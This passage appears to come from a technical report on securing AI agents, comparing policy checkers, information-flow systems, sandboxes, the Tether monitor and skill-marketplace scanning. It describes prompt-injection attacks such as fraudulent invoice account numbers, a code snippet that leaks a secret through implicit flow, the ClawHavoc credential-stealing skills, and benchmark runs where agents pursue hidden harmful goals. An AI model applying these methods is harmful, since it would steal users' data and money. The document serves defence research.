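AgentSpec's conditions can use the agent's history but are hard to verify, while Progent's are easier to verify but don't use it. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to get both advantages by reducing the history to a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. One records where an argument came from, another whether the destination is trusted, and another whether the agent still needs an approval from an earlier step. The policy applies only to these records, not to the raw text.

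The policy has three parts. Task permissions list the tools and resources that the user's request needs. Hard invariants, such as a ban on sending data out because of an injected instruction, apply to every task. Procedural obligations set conditions for uncertain cases. For example, the agent may have to ask the user first when the origin of an argument is unclear. In the invoice example, the agent reads every account number from an invoice, so banning account numbers that come from documents would stop all payments. A workable rule would require approval only when an account number from a document is also missing from the supplier list.

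A language model drafts the policy before deployment, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. An SMT solver then tests the draft against safety requirements that the designers set. For each requirement, it searches for a combination of records *r* and a verdict *v* such that

Policy(*r*, *v*) and not Requirement(*r*, *v*).

The solver looks for a case where the policy would give a verdict that the requirement rules out. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. If none exists, the solver has proved that the policy meets the requirement for every possible combination of records. No solver has to run while the agent works, because the policy is fixed by then.

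The proof covers only the records, which may be wrong. Ordinary code fills in some records, but a language model fills in those that require understanding text, including where an argument came from. If the model records the attacker's account number as something the user supplied, the policy will correctly apply its rules to false information. Restricting the model to a short list of answers limits what an attacker can make it record, but the answer still depends on the model's judgement.

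The table shows results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often require following instructions from third parties.

| Benchmark | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov with its AgentDyn policy | 22.4% | 0% |
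| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov with its AgentDojo policy | 10.0% | 0% |

ActGov appears much better than Progent on AgentDyn, but it had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues developed its policy on half of the benchmark's attack cases, over ten rounds with human review. They then tested both systems on the other half. When they used a policy developed on a different benchmark, no attacks succeeded, but the agent could do little of its work. ActGov therefore seems best suited to an organisation whose agent repeats similar tasks and that has the resources to develop a policy for them.

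### Sandboxes, credentials and gateways

Engineers also restrict what a program can access after a tool call starts it. In the redesigned Azure SRE Agent, the virtual machine that runs the model's code has no access to the control software's files. The agent can freely install packages and start programs inside the virtual machine. Outbound network connections are off by default, and the agent cannot change the controls. It could try to upload a screenshot to a text-recognition service, but the connection would fail.

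Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter kind of sandbox, because containers on one computer share the operating system's core, called the kernel. A flaw in the kernel could let code escape from a container. Virtual machines have their own kernels, and the processor helps isolate each virtual machine from the others.

Stolen credentials can still do harm when unknown destinations are blocked, because a thief may want to use them at a destination the agent needs, such as GitHub. Microsoft therefore keeps real credentials out of the virtual machine. When a program in the machine asks to log in, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine replaces with a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, such as pushing changes to a single branch of a repository, so an attacker gains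 nothing by copying it.

Secrets can also reach the model in the data it reads, like the credential that the agent found in a customer's repository. Microsoft is testing software that removes recognised secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

None of these measures would have prevented the mistaken shutdown, because the agent used a valid login for an operation it was allowed to perform. Microsoft now lets the agent read without asking, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but crude, since it treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical one. Although they support fixed limits, they are also building an independent guard that scores the risk of each action within them, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. They cite Claude Code's auto mode as a step in the same direction.

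A shared agent also needs separate permissions for different users. Without them, someone with little authority could get the agent to do things they are not allowed to do themselves, or save a misleading note in its memory that affects an administrator's later session. Before the model starts work, Microsoft's design uses the user's role to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available, and the agent can never have more authority than that user.

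Firms that don't build their own agent can add a gateway, which checks calls before they reach the tools. Microsoft offers one in its Agent Governance Toolkit, a free package released as a public preview in April 2026. The gateway sits between an agent and its MCP servers and allows, denies or requests approval for each call. The toolkit can also connect to popular agent frameworks through their built-in extension points, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*.

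Microsoft (2026) presents installation as one command and a few lines of configuration. But if a developer forgets to load a policy, the toolkit allows every call, and its dashboard may still label the agent "governed". Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* recommends a strict mode that denies anything that no rule allows. It also states that the toolkit does not isolate programs from the operating system, record whether an allowed action succeeded, or withdraw credentials when an agent moves on to another task.

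| Layer | What it can check | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call policy or gateway | The tool's name and arguments | What a program does once it starts |
| File sandbox | Which files a process tries to open or change | Whether a permitted change is correct |
| Network sandbox | Which destination a process contacts | Whether a permitted destination should receive this data |
| Single-use credential | Whether a request matches the approved destination and operation | Whether the operation is a good idea |

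### Where an argument came from

Critics object that a rule on a single call does not account for where the call's arguments came from. In Microsoft's example, an agent finds a confidential personnel document with a permitted search, then summarises it in a permitted Slack message. Both calls follow the rules, but together they leak the document. Microsoft plans policies that cover sequences of calls, but the toolkit does not yet have them.

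The supplier list avoids this problem because the firm knows the acceptable accounts in advance. If an account is on the list, it doesn't matter whether the model took the number from the user or from a hostile invoice. Many tasks have no such list. For example, a user who asks an agent to reply to every job applicant can't name the recipients beforehand.

Progent's Slack example has the same weakness. After the first expansion, the agent may post to anyone, and the next revision restricts it to the name a tool returned. If an attacker controlled that tool's result, the policy could restrict the agent to messaging the attacker. The solver would classify this change as a narrowing, so it would take effect without approval. The guarantee prevents permissions from growing but does not ensure that the remaining permissions are appropriate.

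AgentSpec and ActGov can take history into account, but AgentSpec needs someone to write a suitable function, and ActGov relies on a model to identify the source. A more systematic solution is to label data when it arrives and carry the label through every later step.

### What a command leaves out

Shell commands are harder for these policies to control. A payment call has separate fields for the payee, account and amount, but a shell command is a single piece of text that can start almost any program. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Azure SRE Agent can run any operation available through Azure's command-line program. A rule that checks only the program's name cannot distinguish a harmless query from a deletion.

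AgentSpec's rules for coding agents search the text for dangerous commands, such as the standard delete command in a Python program. But the program could delete the same files with another function, or assemble the command from fragments as it runs. There is even less to check when a command only names a script, such as `python process.py`. Wang and colleagues describe checks on source text as an initial safeguard and suggest that tracing how data moves through a program would make them more accurate.

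One solution is not to give the agent a shell. The bookkeeper's agent could do its work with one tool that reads invoices and another that submits payments, and the policy would then cover everything it can do. If the invoice skill needs a script to extract the text, the firm can run the script in a sandbox without network access. If the script needs the network and can reach the bank, it might send a payment directly, without making a `submit_payment` call that the policy can check. The firm can prevent this by keeping the bank login outside the sandbox, where only the payment tool can use it.

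A coding agent is harder to confine because it needs to run programs it has just written and change files throughout a project. A sandbox can keep it inside the project folder, but a harmful edit there looks much like a useful one. To detect the harm, a defender may have to trace what the agent's commands do as they run, including the programs they start and the files they change.

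## The case for tracking data and watching what commands do

A command that uploads a status report to an outside website is harmless until the agent copies a confidential file into the report. The command stays the same, so a rule that checks each call on its own has to allow both uploads or block both. Researchers who favour tracking data argue that a monitor should record where data came from and use that to decide whether to allow a call. When the agent uses a shell, the monitor should also observe which files and servers each command touches.

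Some researchers label the values that pass between an agent's tools, and others trace programs as they run. Both use information flow control, which labels data by secrecy or trust and restricts where it may go. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out its mathematics in 1976.

### Labels that follow the data

The simplest version has two labels, public and sensitive. Suppose an agent combines a public price list with a sensitive payroll file. The result is sensitive, because anyone who reads it could learn what people earn. In general, combined data takes the strictest label of anything that went into it. If ⊔ stands for "the stricter of", the whole rule is:

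- public ⊔ public = public
- public ⊔ sensitive = sensitive
- sensitive ⊔ sensitive = sensitive

A deterministic check then compares the label with the destination. A public website may receive only public data, while the payroll server may receive public or sensitive data. Rewording the data does not help an attacker, because a French summary of the payroll file is still sensitive.

A label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, then only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for emails, with the sender and recipients as the permitted readers.

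Defending against prompt injection requires a different pair of labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted, and a policy can allow only trusted data to influence a decision to send money. But once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes may reflect that email, so every later tool call is untrusted too. When Costa and colleagues added labels and a policy to an otherwise ordinary agent, it completed 37.5 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, down from 98.8 per cent. Newer designs try to complete more of these tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

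### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, to go to their manager. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
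2. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. When the program needs someone to read the emails, the interpreter passes them to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against a policy.

One of the emails may contain an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. Even if the second model tries to follow it, the model can only return a summary, which the attacker can make false. The program already contains exactly one message, addressed to the manager, and nothing in an email can add another.

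*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had altered the document. The CaMeL team had excluded that case from what the system was meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

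Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves on the banking tasks, with two newer models. With its policies switched off, it completed 67 to 71 per cent of tasks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 37.5 per cent. Planning first therefore stopped nearly every attack in this suite, and the checks on labels stopped the last few but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The suite has only 16 tasks, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task completion from defences of this kind at up to 30 per cent across AgentDojo.

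Two of the five successful attacks show why the policies are needed. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out any action the file listed, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

A plan written in advance also suits some tasks better than others. An agent that operates a computer through its screen cannot predict which window will open or which button will be missing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such tasks produced plans that averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

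### A leak in the interpreter

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them correctly. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the language's habits, such as changing course when an error occurs, make strong guarantees about data hard to give. Garby and colleagues found a concrete gap. A program like this one can reveal whether a secret bank balance is above a million:

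```
keep = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000000:
    keep = False
if keep:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the interpreter sets `keep` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the line that would change `rich`. Because it labels only the variables it changes, `rich` stays public and true, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the stranger learns the answer either way.

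An outsider would struggle to get such a program into CaMeL, since the planning model never reads the outsider's text. The gap matters more to anyone who distrusts the planning model. Denning described this problem in the 1970s, and its presence in a carefully designed modern system is a reason to want proofs about the tracking code.

### Letting the agent look when it has to

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop rather than using a fixed program. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents.

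Some tasks do depend on the contents. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that an email requests, the agent has to find out whether the email contains a request. It can ask an isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no. A single yes or no cannot carry an instruction, so a policy may accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. The agent can also open the variable and read everything, an option CaMeL does not offer. The agent's context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any further consequential actions.

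These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Tasks | No protection | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers many of the lost tasks everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allows most tools to act on untrusted data and GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, raised the travel figure to 68 per cent. Some of the remaining losses are unavoidable because, by Costa and colleagues' count, about 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads.

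The unprotected agent fell to 152 injections. With the policy on, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy deliberately allowed. But they had labelled a field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack was labelled correctly. The result is good evidence that FIDES enforces its policy, but it doesn't show whether a firm would label its own data correctly. FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent uses a secret to choose between two harmless tools, it can reveal the secret to anyone who sees which tool it called.

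### Winning back the lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, object to how researchers usually measure how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. An unprotected agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, but a real product makes the user approve each consequential action. They think the fair comparison is how many tasks an agent finishes without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, while FIDES finished 50.1 per cent.

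The paper's own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent. It tells the model what the labels and policies are, so the model can look for a compliant route. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But a user who endorses an email without noticing a planted line also marks that line as trusted. The tests assumed that users would catch planted lines.

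Garby and colleagues worked on the tracking code. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved that, in any program written in it, secret inputs cannot affect what an outsider observes, apart from whether the program finishes. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematical proofs, and the proofs describe the same interpreter that runs the agent. Their agent, Randori, may endorse data too, but it must choose what to endorse while planning, before it reads anything untrusted. With its policies always on, Randori completed 65 to 75 per cent of the banking tasks, depending on the model. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the same case, where a file tells the agent whom to pay.

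A compiler can do some of this tracking before anything runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write their actions as programs in Scala, whose compiler tracks which permissions each piece of code uses. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and only code with no access to files or the network can process it. The agent can have a secret report summarised, but the compiler rejects any program that could send the contents elsewhere. No secrets leaked in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the wrapper, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in 8 of 11 cases where the user asked for them outright or under a pretext. The agents lost little ability with the wrapper in place. Scores on customer-service tasks rose slightly, and the share of software faults that MiniMax fixed fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent.

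The guarantee from Odersky and colleagues stops applying when the agent starts an outside program, because the compiler has no information about what that program does. CaMeL and FIDES have the same limit because they need tools with known effects, and an agent with a shell can start almost any program.

### Running a command on approval

Researchers at Google and two American universities built Tether, which runs a shell command where the effects can still be undone, observes them, and then decides whether to keep them. It does not try to predict the effects beforehand. The method relies on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server.

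1. Tether places a disposable layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing tool called strace records the system calls. A proxy, which all network traffic has to pass through, holds each outgoing request.
3. Tether translates the record into a short list of abstract actions. There are eleven, including read, write, copy, delete, upload and gaining administrator rights.
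4. It checks each action against the policy and the current labels.
5. If the policy permits everything so far, Tether forwards the held request and, at the end, applies the file changes to the real disk. Otherwise it discards them.

The translation is conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even though the program may have written something unrelated. If the program has read several files, the new file gets the strictest of their labels. If the program prints its output, the text goes to the model, so Tether assumes the agent has seen every file the program read.

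Tether keeps a label for each file and one for the agent's own context. Write *σ*(*f*) for the label of file *f* and *T* for the label of the context. Leaving aside some details about folders, the main updates are:

- The agent reads *f*: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*).
- A command copies *f* to *g*: *σ*(*g*) becomes *σ*(*f*), and *T* stays the same.
- The agent writes to *g*: *σ*(*g*) becomes *σ*(*g*) ⊔ *T*.

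Copying a sensitive file does not make the agent's context sensitive, because the file's contents never reach the model. The agent can therefore move the file any number of times and still upload a public one. Once it has read the sensitive file, anything it writes counts as sensitive too.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company's server inventory, `servers.csv`, which is sensitive, and a status report, `report.txt`, which is public. The policy allows the agent to upload only public files to GitHub. The agent proposes three commands:

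| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Verdict | Label of `report.txt` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Block | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical. If the agent passed the inventory through one or more temporary files, the label would follow each copy, whereas rules over the call history have to specify every intermediate step. If the agent copies a public template into another report and uploads that report, Tether allows it.

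### What Lean proves about the policy

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language inside Lean, so the policy that runs is the same object the proofs describe. Some proofs apply to every policy. They show that adding a permissive rule never cancels a prohibition, the order of rules makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged.

Others concern the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests. They proved seven properties of it, which together say that on any permitted run:

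- data labelled secret never enters the agent's context, provided the run starts without any
- secret data never leaves the local machine or network, and sensitive data goes no further than that and the task's own services
- the agent sends nothing to a blocked host, and contacts only approved hosts where the task has a list of them
- the agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions
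- after reading sensitive or untrusted data, the agent cannot gain administrator rights or use most of those exceptions

The proofs use induction to show that these properties hold for runs of any length. No single permitted action can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so no sequence of them can either. A language model drafts each proof, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. If a property is false, the model looks for a sequence of permitted actions that violates it.

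The theorems are about abstract actions, so they remain true even if Tether misses a copy, leaves `report.txt` labeled public and allows the upload. The trusted base therefore includes a large amount of software: the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the disposable layer, the proxy, the code that translates system calls, and Lean itself.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had a Gemini model try to steal files or alter protected ones in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The first version of Tether let 40 per cent of the attacks through, partly because it missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The attacks were limited to operations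 that Tether models, because a second language model rejected any other commands.

### Results on recorded runs

In the main tests, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena covers software work in ten simulated company environments. In the hostile runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its assigned task. For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

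| Benchmark | Monitor | Hostile runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
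| LinuxArena | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether is clearly better on the first benchmark. On the second, it blocked two or three more hostile runs than auto mode, but auto mode with the policy blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where watching what commands do should help most.

The comparison favours Tether because Sistla and colleagues kept only runs in which Tether could capture and interpret every action. A perfect score therefore means that Tether stopped the attacks it was able to model. They also refined the policy by trying drafts on runs from the benchmarks and describe no separate set for the final test, so the false positive rates are probably somewhat too low. An organisation with new kinds of task can expect more false alarms until it has adjusted the policy.

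Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task did not require, and 7 involved undeclared servers. A careful administrator might want to know about those. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used the secret files' contents, so it treats them as used and blocks what follows. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of monitoring system calls.

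These rates are per run, and a run may contain many commands, so they are not comparable with the 0.4 per cent of single calls that Anthropic reported for auto mode. At a rate of 5 per cent, an organisation with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have about 50 false alarms a day, or about 350 for each attack if it were attacked once a week.

### What Tether leaves out

Some of the excluded runs contained attacks that break no rule about data, such as malicious code written into a file the agent was supposed to edit. Of the excluded runs they could replay, Sistla and colleagues placed 28.2 per cent in this category on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent on LinuxArena.

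Many others used background programs, which keep running after strace has stopped, or databases, whose contents Tether cannot label row by row. Tether can at least detect both, and a stricter policy that blocks them or asks the user would intercept a further 36.3 per cent of the runs on the first benchmark and 71.5 per cent on the second. Such a policy would heavily restrict developers whose work involves starting servers and querying databases, and Sistla and colleagues do not report how many harmless runs it would stop. They also give percentages without counts, so readers cannot work out what proportion of all the attacks Tether would catch.

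Tether also has practical limits. It blocks some faster ways for programs to exchange data because strace cannot follow them, and it can read encrypted web traffic only when the destination is one of the benchmark's simulated services. Sistla and colleagues say that strace slowed their experiments significantly, though they give no measurement, and they suggest replacing it with a faster mechanism in the operating system's kernel.

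### The invoice under both designs

Given the bookkeeper's request, CaMeL's planning model might write something like this, where `ask_reader` is the model without tools:

```
for file in list_files("march/"):
    text = read_file(file)
    bill = ask_reader("payee, account, amount", text)
    submit_payment(bill.payee, bill.account, bill.amount)
```

A planted line telling the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger would have no effect, because the program never sends email. The grey line is harder to defend against because it changes the account number, which the program has to take from the invoice. A policy that requires trusted arguments blocks every honest payment as well as the fraudulent one.

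The firm could endorse the invoices, but then the theft succeeds. Labels record only that a number came from an invoice, so they can't distinguish a fraudulent number from the right one. The same problem defeated Randori twice and appeared in CaMeL's own evaluation. Garby and colleagues regard it as the limit of what information flow control can do.

It would help to restrict the isolated model's answer, as FIDES allows. The model could choose one name from the firm's list of approved suppliers, and ordinary code could then take the account number from that list, so the bank would never receive an account number from the invoice. An attacker could still get the wrong supplier paid, or the wrong amount, but could not add an account. As with fixed permissions, most of the protection comes from the supplier list, and the labels ensure that the agent cannot bypass it.

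Tether would observe a program reading an invoice and uploading something to the bank. The outbound rules in its test policy check how secret the data is and where it is going, but not whether it is trusted. If the firm had approved the bank as a destination and given its invoices a label that allows them to be sent outside the firm, Tether would allow both the honest payment and the fraudulent one. Tether's upload action has no field for a payee or an amount, so the firm could not check payments against its supplier list at this level either.

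A hostile invoice skill might include a script that reads the payroll file and tries to send it to an outside server, while the agent's only command is `python process.py`. Tether would record the script opening a sensitive file, hold the request at the proxy and drop it.

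## The case for screening skills before they are installed

A hostile invoice skill's folder has to contain the script that steals the payroll file or an instruction to download it. Anyone who examines the folder before installation could find either one, and because nothing has run yet, there is no damage to undo. Supporters of screening want marketplaces to automate this examination. One check at the marketplace protects everyone who later installs the skill, including people who could not read a script.

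They also point out that attackers repeat themselves, so a scanner that recognises one malicious skill can catch hundreds like it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 malicious skills that all pair a harmless cover story with a concealed payload, usually a program that steals credentials or installs malware. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. The same trick appeared in 86.3 per cent of them, and two accounts had published 81 per cent.

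Part of that repetition arises because Guo and colleagues started from skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for others by the same accounts. A careful attacker who published a single skill would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

*Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares today's skill marketplaces to the app stores and browser-extension stores of a decade ago. According to Unit 42, those stores stabilised only after automated checks became routine.

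### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these seemed to come from one campaign.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation and offered things people wanted. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 had names similar to that of the marketplace's installation tool, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation told users to install an extra program before using the skill, and that program was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

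The skill's folder contained only the instruction to fetch the malware. A scanner that checked scripts but ignored the documentation would have found little.

Reports of ClawHavoc give three different totals. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills. By 16 February Koi had found 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9 to about 7.7 per cent. Both of Koi's totals include some skills from outside the campaign. The largest figure, 1,184, comes from Antiy CERT, the incident-response team of a Chinese security company. Guo and colleagues describe it as the number of malicious skills that attackers uploaded, so it may include some that were no longer on the marketplace when Koi scanned it.

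Other companies' estimates for the same marketplace vary even more. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender analysis that found malicious payloads in about 17 per cent of skills in the first weeks after OpenClaw's release. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9 per cent. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published on 2 February, reported hundreds of malicious skills detected within a few days.

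### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

Surveys of other marketplaces produced figures that seem to disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after excluding duplicates, deleted skills and others that were unusable. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. A month later, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and confirmed that 157, or 0.16 per cent, were malicious.

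The surveys measured different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless code and any pattern that could lead to harm, because their method cannot reliably distinguish these. For example, they count a skill as vulnerable if it installs the newest version of a library instead of a specified one. This is careless because an attacker might take over the library, but the skill itself does not steal anything.

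They also report that 5.2 per cent of skills contained patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". They rated the patterns in advance, so any skill that matches one is counted, whatever the skill is for. The share is more than 30 times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious a month later.

Scanners flag a skill when it triggers a rule, which may have nothing to do with its author's intentions. Snyk's *malware-analysis* (2026), an audit shown on the skills.sh marketplace, warns about a malware-investigation skill because it reads reports submitted by strangers, which could contain a prompt injection. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the author is malicious. Risky behaviour is also common among ordinary skills. In ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms*, 33 per cent of the analysed skills use the internet without restriction and 23 per cent run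 commands, while fewer than 1 per cent send gathered data to an outside destination.

To call a skill malicious, researchers need evidence of deliberate abuse. Liu, Chen and colleagues narrowed their 98,380 skills in three steps:

1. Pattern matching on scripts and instructions, with a language model to help with the instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each flagged skill several times in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. In 762 cases they observed something suspicious, such as the fake credentials leaving the container.
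3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 independently and agreed that 157 were malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

The marketplaces removed all 157. One attacker, who impersonated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1 per cent of them.

The true number of malicious skills was higher, because Liu, Chen and colleagues rechecked 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 per cent were malicious. If that rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, they missed about 78, which would raise the malicious share to about 0.24 per cent. Most of the rechecked skills contained code that never activated during the one-minute test, and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

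The scanner in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and two of the paper's authors confirmed by hand that 400 of the flagged skills were malicious.

| Survey | Skills | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | At least one weakness or risky pattern |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | Flagged as suspicious |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious |
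| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | About 0.27% | Confirmed malicious |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 11.9% | Judged malicious, during a campaign |

The most recent large analysis, published by VirusTotal in October 2026, covers 35,878 skills submitted for checking. People tend to submit files they already suspect, so the collection is useful for studying attacks but a poor guide to how common they are.

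### How a scanner reaches a verdict

SkillSpector, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, combines the main techniques. The documentation in NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. A scan has up to five parts:

1. The scanner searches every file for text typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore safety rules or a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately.
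2. It breaks scripts down into their individual operations, looks for dangerous ones, and traces whether data from files or stored credentials can reach the network.
3. It compares the files with signatures of known malware and looks up the skill's software libraries in a public database of known flaws.
4. It compares what the code can do with the permissions in the manifest.
5. If the user switches this part on, a language model examines the findings in context, discards those with an innocent explanation, and checks whether the skill's description matches its behaviour.

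SkillSpector then calculates a risk score. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3. A score up to 20 counts as safe, 21 to 50 calls for caution, and anything higher means "do not install".

Suppose the hostile invoice skill's script reads the payroll file and sends it to an outside server. Sending data to an external address is a medium finding, and a flow from a file to the network is a high one. If nothing else matches, the score is (10 + 25) × 1.3 = 45.5, which calls for caution. A legitimate script that read invoices and sent payment details to the bank would match the same two patterns and get the same score. A harmless test script that read its settings from environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and started another program could produce two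 high findings and score 65.

The language model is meant to separate such cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their own scanner on 200 skills that people had labelled. Adding a model to review the alerts from pattern matching raised the share that were correct from 71.4 to 86.7 per cent, but lowered the share of vulnerable skills found from 91.2 to 82.5 per cent. NVIDIA reports almost the same accuracy for SkillSpector's alerts, about 87 per cent, but cites this study as its research background, so its figure may not come from a separate test.

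### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

A password manager has to read passwords, and a weather skill does not. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, therefore compare each skill with its own description. They use a fixed list of 29 capabilities, which includes reading files, sending data over the network, using credentials and giving the agent instructions that override the user's. Let *D* be the set of capabilities a skill declares and *A* the set its code and instructions actually use. There are two kinds of mismatch:

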